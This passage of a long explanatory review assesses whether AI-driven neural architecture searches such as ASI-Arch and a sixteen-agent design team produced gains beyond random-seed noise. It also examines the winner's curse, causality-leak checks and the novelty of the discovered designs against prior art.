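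At 150 million weights, Context-First DeltaNet beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on every measure except common sense, where it scored 43.29 against 43.60. At 1.3 billion weights, it scored best on every measure. Some of the margins are small, and Liu and colleagues trained each network only once, so random variation between training runs may account for part of them.

The search used a shorter retrieval test than the one in the table. The test gave the model the first token of the answer and had it predict the rest one at a time, supplying the correct token after each prediction. The model passed if every prediction was right. On this test, Context-First DeltaNet scored 50.00% and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 28.91%. On the scales worked out above, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the new design's utility of 1.04.

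About 60% of the retrieval gain came from the easiest task, finding a number in repetitive filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, Context-First DeltaNet passed the search's test 98.4% of the time, getting every later token of the answer right once it had the first. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it succeeded only 1.0% of the time, against 19.2% for Gated DeltaNet-2. Unless the two tests differ in some other way, nearly all of its failures came from getting the first token wrong. So nearly half of the winning utility came from a task on which the design was mostly worse than its baseline in the full test. Its higher average for hidden items at this size comes from other tasks, such as finding a number in about 2,000 tokens of ordinary text (81.0% against 45.6%).

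The failure disappeared in the larger model, which found the number in 4,000 tokens of filler 99.6% of the time. But its overall lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 at finding hidden items was only 0.43 points. Across 14 combinations of task and text length, it won six, lost six and tied two. With about 4,000 tokens of text, it found a long random identifier much more often (50.4% against 18.8%) but found a number in ordinary text less often (74.2% against 89.2%).

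The baseline's score varies far more than that between research groups. On the same 14 combinations, Gated DeltaNet-2 averages 79.0 in the results of Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 71.6 in those of Oh, Yun and colleagues (*Integral DeltaNet*, 2026), and 66.9 in those of Liu and colleagues. The first two groups trained on the full 100 billion tokens and used batches a quarter the size of Liu and colleagues', so their models had nearly five times as many updates. That may explain much of the gap. The difference in training also means that Context-First DeltaNet has not yet been compared with its baseline under the training recipe that worked best for the baseline.

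Oh and colleagues had themselves designed a second memory for Gated DeltaNet-2, a full matrix that keeps a slow running average of the first memory's past states. It raised the hidden-item average from 71.6 to 75.9 and accuracy on real documents from 32.3 to 34.5, while the context vector raised them by only 0.4 and 0.9 points. But it adds a second matrix to every head and makes generating each token take about 50% longer, whereas the context vector adds almost no computation.

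### Testing the team

Liu and colleagues tested the team by running the search again in three altered versions. The agents had no disciplinary profiles in the first version, lost their private notes after every attempt in the second, and took turns in a fixed order in the third. The second and third versions reused the first 16 attempts of the original search, while the first started from scratch.

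| Version of the team | Best utility | Designs trained | Designs that beat their parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 63 | 9 of 41 |
| No disciplinary profiles | 0.54 | 67 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 65 | 5 of 32 |
| Fixed order of turns | 0.76 | 68 | 15 of 46 |

The full team trained the fewest designs but found the best one. It was also still improving late in the search, finding its best design on attempt 68, while the team without profiles found its best on attempt 22.

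But each version ran only once, and a run's best utility depends on a single design. The full team's designs beat their parents 22% of the time, compared with 29% without profiles and 33% with a fixed order, though a strong parent is harder to beat. Without profiles, 41 of the 57 proposals that built on an earlier candidate used another agent's work, about the same share as in the full team (41 of 54).

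The benefit of the adaptive rule is also hard to explain. An agent earns a reward only by beating the best design so far, so most of the 80 attempts must have earned no reward. The bonus for agents with few attempts would then have mostly determined which agent went next, and the order would have been fairly close to a fixed rotation.

These comparisons also have the same weakness as the retrieval test, because they rank the teams by utility. They are evidence about which team found the highest-scoring design, but Liu and colleagues did not report full evaluations of the three changed teams' designs.

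They did fully evaluate the winner of one more search, which used the same team but based utility on language modelling alone. That design had a much better perplexity on LAMBADA than Context-First DeltaNet (46.40 against 52.33) but did worse on Wikipedia text (34.59 against 33.84), common sense (42.25 against 43.29) and hidden items (26.73 against 29.76). Liu and colleagues concluded that a search should directly measure the abilities it is meant to improve, because perplexity averages over so many tokens that the few containing an answer hardly affect it. Yet when the models had to find a number in 4,000 tokens of filler and write it out, the design from the language-modelling search succeeded 33.4% of the time and Context-First DeltaNet 1.0%, although only Context-First DeltaNet's search had rewarded retrieval.

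## Are the reported gains larger than chance would produce?

Two training runs of the same architecture end with different scores because each run starts from different random weights and usually processes the training text in a different order. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order, and the resulting variation in scores is called seed noise. If seed noise is as large as the difference between two architectures, one run of each cannot show which is better. Most comparisons in the searches described so far used one run of each architecture.

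### How much scores vary between seeds

In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu reports that changing only the random seed can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Papers on models at this scale often present gains of 2 points or less as progress.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared training runs that differed only in their seed, with five runs at each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Between steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the runs' predictions diverged sharply, even though every run kept getting better at predicting text. Runs of the larger models then slowly came back into agreement. Runs of the smallest models never did, and ended training agreeing about as little as they had at the start.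 Runs agreed most on common words and grammatical words, and least on rare words, nouns and verbs. Benchmark questions tend to depend on the words where runs agree least, so two runs can have nearly the same loss and still get different questions right.

ASI-Arch's search trained 20-million-weight networks for 2,000 steps, on a billion tokens. The models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied trained on about two million tokens per step, so they would have reached a billion near step 480. By either count, ASI-Arch scored its candidates at a stage of training when the random seed matters a lot in networks of that size.

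Longer training makes real gains easier to distinguish from chance. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens each. One comparison was between an ordinary Transformer and one with added short convolutions. At 100 billion tokens, the gain from the convolutions had generally been smaller than the seed noise. At a trillion or more, they raised the average of 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and in all four settings the worst run with convolutions beat the best run without them. So a real gain of about a point can be hidden by seed noise in the runs that most academic groups can afford.

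The 64 runs varied the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) rather than the seed because each large run was expensive. They also used better training text than the earlier study, and Allen-Zhu could not say whether the text or the extra tokens made the difference visible. Even in these long runs, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by 2 or 3 points between consecutive checkpoints.

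### The lead of 0.97 points

ASI-Arch's best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on 14 benchmarks, but each model was run only once at 1.3 billion weights. Whether these runs used 15 billion or 100 billion tokens, they were far shorter than the trillion-token runs in which Allen-Zhu could tell architectures apart.

An average over many benchmarks varies less between runs than a score on one benchmark, because some of the random variation cancels. Suppose two runs of one architecture typically differ by 2 to 4 points on each benchmark, and the benchmarks vary independently. Their averages over 14 benchmarks would then typically differ by 2/√14 to 4/√14, or about 0.5 to 1.1 points. The lead of 0.97 points falls inside this range. It is also the largest lead among ASI-Arch's five finalists. If someone trained DeltaNet six times and compared the best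 of five runs with the sixth, the best would lead by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average.

This may be too harsh, because Allen-Zhu wrote that seeds can cause swings of 2 to 4 points, not that they usually do. If the noise is smaller, the same lead is stronger evidence. The finalists also did well as a group, averaging 51.60 compared with 50.96 for the three human designs, and that difference does not depend on one lucky run. On the same assumptions, the difference is between 1.2 and 2.3 times its standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance), which is suggestive at best.

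The individual benchmark scores are more informative than the average. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the ASI-Arch paper, reports scores for the same designs with 340 million weights, and Xu, Mi and colleagues give the scores at 1.3 billion. The table shows FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet, in points, on the eight benchmarks that appear in both.

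| Benchmark | 340 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | +2.97 | +2.06 |
| HellaSwag | +1.38 | +2.18 |
| ARC-easy | +1.43 | +0.88 |
| Social IQA | +0.46 | +2.04 |
| PIQA | +0.98 | −0.21 |
| ARC-challenge | −0.35 | −0.59 |
| WinoGrande | +0.16 | +4.26 |
| BoolQ | +7.01 | +1.53 |
| Average | +1.75 | +1.52 |

The average lead is similar at both sizes, but it comes from different benchmarks. At 1.3 billion weights, WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun-like blank refers to, accounts for 31% of the total gain over all 14 benchmarks. In the smaller models, WinoGrande contributes almost nothing, and half the lead comes from BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions.

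BoolQ is a particularly unreliable benchmark for comparing these networks. About 62% of its answers are yes, so a program that always answered yes would score 62, and none of the eight larger networks did much better than that. A score in the low fifties probably means only that a network tended to answer no. Among the smaller models, DeltaNet scored 52.23 and Gated DeltaNet 60.12, but among the larger ones DeltaNet scored 60.58 and Gated DeltaNet 53.98. The larger Gated DeltaNet trails DeltaNet by an average of 0.58 points over all 14 benchmarks, but by only 0.12 without BoolQ. BoolQ also accounts for more than half of the 1.97-point lead that the 2025 paper reported for PathGateFusionNet.

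The leads on LAMBADA and HellaSwag seem less likely to be due to chance. They appear at both model sizes, and HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so luck in the choice of questions matters less. Both tests involve finding a likely continuation of a text, which is close to what the networks are trained to do.

On the six benchmarks that the search never used, FusionGatedFIRNet leads DeltaNet by an average of only 0.25 points, but that figure is noisy too. One of the six, QA4MRE, has just 120 questions, and FusionGatedFIRNet got two fewer of them right than DeltaNet, a difference of 1.67 points. On the other five, its average lead is 0.64 points, so the size of the drop from the old benchmarks to the new ones is uncertain.

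### Picking winners from noisy scores

During the search, ASI-Arch tested each small network on 500 questions per benchmark. If a network has an even chance on each question, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The average of seven such benchmarks has a standard error of about 0.85 points. Comparisons between networks that answer the same questions are somewhat more precise, because the networks' sampling errors are partly correlated. Still, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet differed by only 0.37 points on this average.

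Noise distorts results more when somebody picks the highest score. Suppose that 150 designs are equally good and that their scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 150 scores will on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look 1.3 points better than the typical design. If someone trained it again from a new seed, its expected score would be the average. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) treats it as a problem for any system in which a language model keeps building on its best results.

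Among the designs ASI-Arch lists as successful, a high score in the small test barely predicted a high score in the larger one. With 20 million weights, ten of the listed designs averaged 39.2 or more and ten others averaged 36.63 or less, and the two groups were 3.2 points apart. When Liu, Nan and colleagues retested the designs with 340 million weights, the first group averaged 43.45 and the second 43.36. The gap shrank partly because the list leaves out designs that failed the retest, which narrows the range of later scores. But if the small test had measured a lasting difference between designs, the first group should have kept a lead of more than a tenth of a point.

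Training loss carried over better. The ten listed designs with the lowest loss in the small test averaged about 3.425 in the retest, and the ten with the highest averaged 3.449. This difference of about 0.024 is nearly as large as the difference between DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at this size (0.029).

No design on the list stands out in the retest either. The best, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, scored 44.58, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the list's mean. On average, the best of about a hundred random draws would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

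A design with a lucky score can also become a parent in the search, and the Analyzer's report on it then gives reasons for a score that was due to chance. The search can still make progress, since good designs score higher on average than bad ones, but later designs will be based partly on such reports.

Liu, Nan and colleagues reported 106 successes in 20,000 hours of processor time, and published the straight line relating the two as a scaling law. A constant success rate would produce a straight line. If the search had been learning to find successes more often, the line would have curved upwards.

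The success rate also depends on luck, because every design is compared with the same single DeltaNet run. If all the retested designs were exactly as good as DeltaNet, half of them would beat an average DeltaNet run, and about 69% would beat a run half a standard deviation below average. The October 2026 version reports 105 successes in about 150 retests, or 70%, whereas the 2025 figures give only 27% of about 400 retests. A count of wins against one run cannot distinguish many better designs from one unlucky baseline, so one also has to look at how large the wins are.

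### The case from loss and perplexity

The strongest evidence for ASI-Arch is its perplexity results. Perplexity averages over every token of a text, so it gives a finer measurement than a few hundred right or wrong answers. On Wikipedia text, FusionGatedFIRNet reached 15.77 and DeltaNet 17.00. All five finalists beat all three human designs on this measure, at both 340 million and 1.3 billion weights. If the eight networks were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 56 times at a given size. FusionGatedFIRNet had the lowest perplexity of the eight on both Wikipedia and LAMBADA at both sizes. The researchers had picked the finalists before these runs, so the winner's curse doesn't explain the result.

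The training losses from the retest also suggest that the gains are larger than chance would produce. All 105 successful designs had a lower loss than DeltaNet at 340 million weights, but a design had to surpass DeltaNet to count as a success, so the margins are more informative. In the 2025 list they range from 0.036 to 0.106, and even the smallest is larger than the 0.029 by which Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet. An unlucky DeltaNet run could not by itself explain all of this, because the listed designs also beat Gated DeltaNet's run, though some by only 0.01.

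So the loss gains are probably not luck. That still leaves open whether they come from better designs. One rival explanation is size. Liu, Nan and colleagues give the models in the retest 340 million weights in one place and 400 million in another. DeltaNet's own loss fell from 4.57 at 20 million weights to 3.51 at 340 million, with the same amount of text. If the loss falls by an equal amount each time the size is multiplied by the same factor, going from 340 to 400 million would lower it by another

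(4.57 − 3.51) × ln(400/340) / ln(340/20) ≈ 0.06.

That is more than half of the largest margin on the list. The true effect is likely smaller, because extra weights help less and less when the amount of text is fixed, but it isn't negligible compared with margins this size.

Training settings can also affect scores. ASI-Arch trained every design with one recipe, which may have suited some designs better than others. Allen-Zhu tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, and an ordinary Transformer with 8 billion weights then scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's baseline of the same size, trained on the same data and number of tokens. That gain is larger than any finalist's lead over DeltaNet.

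The baseline is also uncertain. The October 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues gives DeltaNet's loss at 20 million weights as 4.5749 in its list of designs and as 4.3861 in a later section. The second figure may come from a different setup, in which case it can't be compared with the losses of the listed designs. If the setups match, fewer than half of the designs on the 2025 list beat DeltaNet at this size, and FusionGatedFIRNet, with a loss of 4.4233, is not one of them.

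Finally, a real gain in perplexity may not matter much. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu warns against ranking architectures by perplexity early in training, because Mamba-style models often lead at that stage by memorising quickly and still do badly on tasks that need reasoning. FusionGatedFIRNet's modest results on the new benchmarks would fit this, but those benchmarks are too noisy to prove it.

### Reruns and a rival search program

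Xu and colleagues also report two reruns and a comparison with OpenEvolve, an open program that evolves code with a language model. Repeating a search tests whether it dependably produces apparent successes, but not whether a particular winner is really better than DeltaNet, because a second search that uses the same DeltaNet score for comparison is affected by the same luck in that score. Testing a particular winner requires retraining both it and DeltaNet from new seeds.

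Noise also distorts comparisons between search programs' best scores, because the program that is better at finding high scores is also better at finding lucky ones. The circle-packing comparison in the ASI-Evolve paper avoids this because its scores are exact. Xu, Mi and colleagues ran ASI-Evolve, OpenEvolve and GEPA with the same language model, Qwen3-32B, and similar prompts. OpenEvolve varied a lot from run to run and levelled off well below the best known packings. GEPA settled around 2.630. Only ASI-Evolve consistently reached the best known level, about 2.636. This is decent evidence that ASI-Evolve's search method works when the score can be trusted.

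### Speed, memory and leaks

According to Xu and colleagues, the discovered designs train 18 to 32% more slowly than the baseline and need more memory, as expected for layers that add several parallel paths to DeltaNet's one. In the time a finalist takes to train, DeltaNet could train on at least 18% more text, and nobody has reported how much that would narrow the perplexity gap. Better code might recover some of the speed. The 2025 paper made no speed comparison because it lacked optimised GPU code for the new layers, and Xu, Mi and colleagues concede that the designs may not match the best human-engineered ones even after full optimisation.

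A leak of later tokens would be a more serious problem, since it would make the perplexity results meaningless. At 340 million weights, ASI-Arch's automatic 10% limit would allow a loss 0.35 below DeltaNet's, over three times the largest margin on the list. A leak big enough to produce the whole reported gain would therefore pass, which makes the other checks more important. Xu, Mi and colleagues say they had an agent inspect each program and also ran causality tests on the designs that reached the retest. Such a test usually runs the network on two texts that are identical up to some position and different afterwards. If the outputs before that position differ at all, the network is using later tokens.

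The accuracy scores are also some evidence against a large leak, because none of the finalists shows the drop in accuracy that one would tend to cause. Most of these benchmarks are scored by comparing the probabilities that a network gives to several possible answers. A network with access to the tokens it is meant to predict would give high probabilities to the wrong answers as well, which would make the right answer harder to pick out.

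### Replication and use

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the ASI-Arch results, and the cost seems too low to be a good reason. Allen-Zhu's runs took about 5,200 processor-hours per billion weights per trillion tokens. At that rate, training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens would take about 100 hours and cost roughly $250. Five new runs each of DeltaNet and FusionGatedFIRNet would take about 1,000 hours, a twentieth of what the 2025 paper reports for the search and its retests. The real figure would be higher because FusionGatedFIRNet's layer is slower and less optimised. If the finalists needed 100 billion tokens, it would be nearly seven times as high. But five runs of each would cut the standard error of the lead to between 0.2 and 0.5 points, which is small enough to show fairly clearly whether a lead of 0.97 points is larger than chance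 would produce.

Adoption would be another kind of evidence that the gains are real, since a company has good reason to test an architecture carefully before training a large model with it. Allen-Zhu notes that Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, two linear models designed by people, are used in Qwen3-Next and Falcon-H1 respectively, which are large open models that mix linear layers with attention. No released model is known to use one of ASI-Arch's designs, but this is only mild evidence against the designs, because they are recent and companies don't always say which architectures they use.

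### The other searches

The team of sixteen agents that found Context-First DeltaNet also worked with noisy scores. During the search, Liu, An and colleagues used 256 questions from each of eight common-sense benchmarks, which gives a standard error of about 3 points per benchmark and 1.1 points for the average. One unit on the common-sense part of the utility score is about 0.9 points, so a chance difference of one standard error could shift that part by more than one unit.

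On the retrieval part, Context-First DeltaNet led by 21 points, which is too large a lead for luck with the examples to explain. Each task had 64 examples at each of three lengths, or 192 in total, so the standard error for a single task was at most 3.6 points. Luck with the seed might explain the lead, since a network either acquires a retrieval skill during training or doesn't. The design was also the best of 63, and the best of 63 equally good designs would score about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

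The later runs with 1.3 billion weights are better evidence, because they started from scratch after the choice of architecture. The lead in Wikipedia perplexity was 2%, and the lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 in common-sense accuracy was 1.88 points. But the baseline's score is uncertain. In these runs, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 1.08 points below Gated DeltaNet on common sense, whereas Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who designed it, had found it 1.04 points above. The two groups trained their models differently, so random seeds may not explain the whole discrepancy. Still, a lead of 1.88 points is hard to interpret when the two groups' comparisons of the same two human designs differ by about two points.

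Genesys found gains during its search, but the five designs that Cheng and colleagues picked for the largest size did slightly worse on average than the human designs. The part of a high search score that came from luck, or from a design being good only at a small size, did not carry over to the new runs after selection.

The designs that AIRA-Compose assembled from known blocks beat Llama 3.2 by 2.4 and 3.8% at one billion weights. Allen-Zhu attributes swings of about that size on a single benchmark to random seeds. But an average over several benchmarks would vary less, and the designs beat Llama 3.2 consistently, so chance is a less likely explanation for these gains than for a lead of one point. EvoPrompting's largest gains, such as ConcatRep's 39 points on heapsort, are the hardest to attribute to chance.

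## How novel are the discovered designs?

A design can beat its baseline without containing anything new, so its novelty has to be shown separately. A design is new to the run if the search has not tried it before. It is new to the literature if nobody has published it. It is new in principle if it relies on a mechanism that earlier designs lack, such as the delta rule's error correction.

A design can easily be new to the literature. A search space of 10^18 designs contains far more networks than anyone has trained, so almost every network drawn from it at random is unpublished, though few researchers would call such a network an idea.

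### What ASI-Arch's novelty check tests

ASI-Arch's novelty check mainly tests whether a design is new to the run, because it compares each design's rationale only with the rationales from the system's earlier experiments. A layer copied from a 2019 paper would pass if no earlier experiment had copied it.

When the Researcher repeats an earlier rationale, it must try again, with instructions to make a "paradigm shift" and to keep terms from that rationale out of the new design's name. These instructions may push the search in new directions, but the Researcher can also satisfy them by changing its wording, so a new name is weak evidence that the design is new.

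Many of the successful designs have similar names. Of the roughly 100 names on the October 2026 list, all but about eight contain some form of "gate", "route" or "fuse". Fifteen begin with FusionGate, including FusionGate-X, FusionGateX, FusionGate-XL and FusionGate-XR. Xu and colleagues note that some entries share a name and have similar designs. The two entries named FusionGateX had almost the same training loss in the retest (3.4298 and 3.4291), but their average accuracies differed by 0.89 points. AdaptiveTokenRouter and HybridFlowNet have the same losses to four decimal places at both sizes, but different accuracies, which looks like a copying error. The figure of 105 is better read as the number of successful runs than the number of distinct ideas.

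### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the designs' ideas as coming from the research literature, the run's earlier experiments, or neither.

| Designs | Literature | The run's experience | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| The best 105 | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |
| The rest | 51.9% | 37.7% | 10.4% |

These labels are an imperfect measure of novelty. The classifier labels an idea "original" when it cannot trace the idea to the system's notes on about 100 papers or to the system's past experiments. But the language models behind the Researcher were trained on many other papers, and an idea from one of those could also be labeled original. The "experience" label can also hide an idea's source in the literature. If one design takes a gate from a paper and its child keeps that gate, the child's gate is attributed to experience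 even though it originally came from the paper.

The classification can also miss novelty. If results from the search show that one path has shut down, and the search then produces a way to keep it open, the idea comes from experience but might still be new to the literature.

A classifier that relies on the rationales would also reproduce their bias, because the Researcher had instructions to base every change on experimental results and research. The differences between the groups may be partly due to chance. If each design counts once, 6.6% of the best 105 is about seven designs, compared with about eleven at the overall rate.

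The broad pattern is more believable than the exact proportions. About nine-tenths of the ideas matched material that the system itself had given the Researcher. Xu and colleagues welcome this, calling low originality "exactly the behavior one would want" in such a specialised field.

The system did not depend on people to choose that material. In one rerun, GPT-5.5 compiled the literature notes, and the best raw fitness after 120 designs was 2.55 out of 3, compared with 2.52 using notes compiled by people. That difference is smaller than the one between two runs that both used the human notes (2.52 and 2.43). In both cases, the notes came from published research.

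A language model extracted over 5,000 mentions of components from the 1,773 rationales, about three per design. Among the best 105 designs, the mentions were concentrated on gates and convolutions. The rationales for the other designs mentioned a wider range of rare components, including mechanisms borrowed from physics. The search proposed unusual mechanisms, partly because its instructions for repeats suggested them, but they rarely appeared among the best designs. The count is based on the rationales, which may not match what the code computes.

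### One finalist and its ancestors

A prior-art test, of the kind that patent examiners use, doesn't need a classifier. It takes a design apart and looks for each part in earlier work. FusionGatedFIRNet, the ASI-Arch finalist with the highest average accuracy, has an output that is in outline

o_t = g_1 x_t + g_2 F_short(x)_t + g_3 F_long(x)_t + g_4 S_t q_t

where x_t is the direct copy of the input, F_short and F_long are convolutions over shorter and longer stretches of text, S_t q_t is the answer from the delta-rule memory, and each g is an independent gate. Every part has an earlier human version:

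- **The delta-rule memory** is the one that Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought to linear attention in 2021.
- **The fading factor**, which training sets separately for each head, falls between two human designs. RetNet (2023) fixes one factor per head in advance, and Gated DeltaNet (2024) computes a new one for every token.
- **The short convolution** appears in Mamba (2023), where it comes before the memory instead of running beside it.
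- **The long convolution** has a more ambitious relative in Hyena (2023), a language-model design whose filters can span the whole text.
- **The gated direct copy** goes back at least to highway networks (2015), in which a gate decides how much of a layer's input passes through unchanged.
- **Independent gates on parallel paths** appear in Native Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2025, five months before ASI-Arch. It runs three kinds of attention side by side, gives each its own gate and adds the results.

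The exact combination may still be new to the literature, but someone who knew Native Sparse Attention and DeltaNet could have reached it by swapping the paths. In the 2025 version of the ASI-Arch paper, Liu, Nan and colleagues used two designs to illustrate their comparison with Move 37. They described one, HybridGateFlow, as similar to a mixture of experts, a scheme from the early 1990s in which a router weights the outputs of parallel networks.

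### The pull of familiar designs

Language models learn to write networks from existing code, so we would expect them to favour existing designs. Zhu, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *LLM-NAS*, saw signs of this when they asked GPT-4.1 to pick image networks from a benchmark with the same 15,625 designs that LLMatic had searched. When they used a simple prompt, the proposals clustered in a narrow range of speeds. When the prompt asked for varied speeds and included earlier results, the proposals shifted towards faster networks but still left gaps. The proposals covered nearly the whole range only after Zhu and colleagues split the designs into six groups, mainly by how many large convolutions each contains, and searched each group separately.

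Random draws from this benchmark would also be uneven, because about 39% of its designs have exactly one large convolution and only 1.7% have four or more. Zhu and colleagues plotted their prompts against each other but not against random draws, so the plot does not show how much of the clustering is due to GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark also offers only known operations, so this tests how well a model chooses among them rather than whether it can invent new ones.

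Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, argue that a language model's training data limits its proposals to a narrow set of patterns. Their system, LLMasTool, therefore leaves most decisions to an ordinary algorithm, which picks the kind of edit and often also its location and the new module. The language model fills in the rest. To test this, they started from a small image network that reached 24.2% accuracy after one pass through the data, and had each version of the system generate 100 designs.

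| How the system chose each change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The language model wrote the code | 28.62% |
| The language model chose an edit to a tree of modules | 33.44% |
| The same, with a record of past results | 33.45% |
| The same, with ideas drawn at random from papers | 34.98% |
| An algorithm chose the direction, and the prompts either followed or opposed the model's preferences | 34.00% |
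| The same, plus prompts that left the model little to decide | 36.18% |
| The same, plus repeats of successful edits and adaptive choice of edit type | 40.78% |

The language model was Qwen3-8B, which is far weaker than the models behind ASI-Arch or the team of sixteen agents, and a stronger model might plan better. The winning version took its modules from a set of 1,422 that the system had extracted from four public code libraries, and it did not invent anything. Accuracy fell to 33.21% when the system could use only basic modules and those of the starting network. LLMasTool did better than the model's own planning because it recombined human-designed modules more widely.

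Training a language model on its own successes might move it away from familiar designs. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, tried this over 22 cycles with a model of 7 billion weights. In each cycle, the model wrote small image networks from standard parts, a program trained each network for one pass through the data, and the model then trained on the designs that were both accurate and new. The average accuracy of its networks rose from 28.1% in the first cycle to 51.0% in the eighteenth, and 455 designs qualified as new.

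"New" here refers to the text of the code. The program cuts each piece of code into short overlapping runs of tokens and compares two sets of runs, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two pieces of code is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. The program rejects a candidate if its similarity to an earlier design is above about 0.9. Suppose a candidate and an earlier design have 100 distinct runs each and share 94. Together they have 106 distinct runs, so their similarity is 94/106, or 0.89, and the candidate counts as new. Changing a layer's width in a few places could be enough to produce this difference.

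The number of designs admitted per cycle rose from 1 to 38, largely because more candidates passed the accuracy threshold. From the eleventh cycle on, Khalid and colleagues also adjusted the number of candidates to get at least 30 new designs per cycle. The steady supply of new designs is therefore not evidence that the model's designs stayed as varied.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, grouped a model's proposals by idea instead of by text and found that they became far less varied as the model was trained. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ways of training a small language model. At the start, 51 of its 128 proposals used one of two stock ideas, either swapping one standard normalisation for another or averaging the weights from several points in training. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 proposals did.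 The average result improved, but the best result showed no upward trend. A text comparison like that of Khalid and colleagues could still have counted many of those 119 proposals as new if their code differed enough. ASI-Arch does not train its Researcher, so it avoids this cause of narrowing.

Si and colleagues also ran evolutionary searches with stronger models, without training them further. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas for longer, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. The best result cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. By December 2025, people competing on the original version of the task had reached 2.1 minutes.

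Some of the proposals closely matched papers from the previous three months, although the models could not search the literature. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested mixing the previous two or three tokens into each token before attention, "without convolutions". If the mixing is a learned weighted sum, it is a convolution. The proposal is close to the short convolution that Allen-Zhu calls a Canon layer. Reaching a recent idea without looking it up suggests that such models could also reach ideas that nobody has published. But this was a small step, because short convolutions were already common in linear-attention models.

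### Learning from results

A search can also go beyond its language model's prior knowledge by learning from its own results. In *LM-Searcher*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by writing each network as a string of digits, such as 333123, in which each digit stands for an operation, so that familiar names could not help. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights to pick the most promising of several new codes, given earlier codes and their accuracies. During a search, the model chose from ten random codes at a time.

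Hu and colleagues scrambled the list so that the accuracies no longer matched their codes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy fell from 72.96% to 71.89%. Random search had reached 72.07%, so scrambling eliminated the model's whole advantage there, evidently because the model had been using the accuracies. On two other image sets, test accuracy fell by about 0.3 points.

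However, the candidates were drawn at random, so it did not design any of them. A version that had to write the codes itself reached only 69.51%, worse than random search.

Feedback also helped in a search where the language model wrote the ideas. Si and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better with three rounds of 80 ideas, with each round informed by the results so far, than with 240 ideas written without feedback. In LLMasTool, however, a record of past results made no difference when the small language model did all the planning. Feedback can help a search build on good ideas, but none of these experiments tested whether it leads the model to propose mechanisms it would not have proposed otherwise.

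### Recombination and new principles

Critics of ASI-Arch say that it only recombines known parts. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the winning designs as "Swiss-army-knife stacks of gating, routing, and residuals" and the search as "brute-force refinement". The post is a weak source, and LessWrong's moderators marked it as insufficient in quality. It also claims that later designs gained more from the system's own notes than from human papers, but papers remained the larger source of ideas even among the best 105 designs. Still, the prior-art test supports the post's description of the designs.

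Xu and colleagues reply that human science works the same way, and that researchers get their best results more reliably by building on proven techniques than by pursuing novelty for its own sake. Gated DeltaNet supports their argument, since its paper's subtitle, "Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule", names both of the ideas it combines. A prior-art test would find a precedent for each half of that design too, and for almost any design divided finely enough. The central idea of Context-First DeltaNet, the sixteen agents' winning design, likewise came from a published derivation.

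Gated DeltaNet combines its parts more closely than FusionGatedFIRNet does. It fades and corrects the same memory in a single equation, whereas FusionGatedFIRNet mostly runs its parts side by side and adds their outputs. FusionGatedFIRNet does include a fading factor in its delta-rule memory, but Gated DeltaNet had already combined fading with the delta rule.

A new principle should also be useful outside the design it came from. Xu and colleagues tested something like this. They had the system summarise the 105 successful designs as general rules and apply those rules to three other human-designed models with 340 million weights. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2, another linear model. The two small gains could easily be noise from random seeds. GLA started about two points behind the others and ended level with them (47.60, against 47.84 for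 the original Mamba2 and 47.67 for the original HGRN2). The rules may have fixed a weakness that other human designs did not have, which is useful but does not require a new principle.

The delta rule shows what a stronger case for novelty would look like. One can state it in a sentence, without referring to any particular program. It also gives a network an ability that rearranging the older parts would not, because a memory that only adds and fades values cannot replace one without also weakening the others. And it has proved useful in several later models. None of the published designs from these searches has yet met that standard. An old idea can meet it, since the delta rule was about sixty years old when Schlag and colleagues brought it to linear attention. A language model trained on a wide range of text might be well placed to make such a transfer.

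However, the rules of a search can make such a discovery less likely. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, but it limits speed and requires designs to process text in chunks. It would probably have rejected the 2021 version of DeltaNet, which could train on only one token at a time.

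## Can a person read a discovered design and trust the explanation that comes with it?

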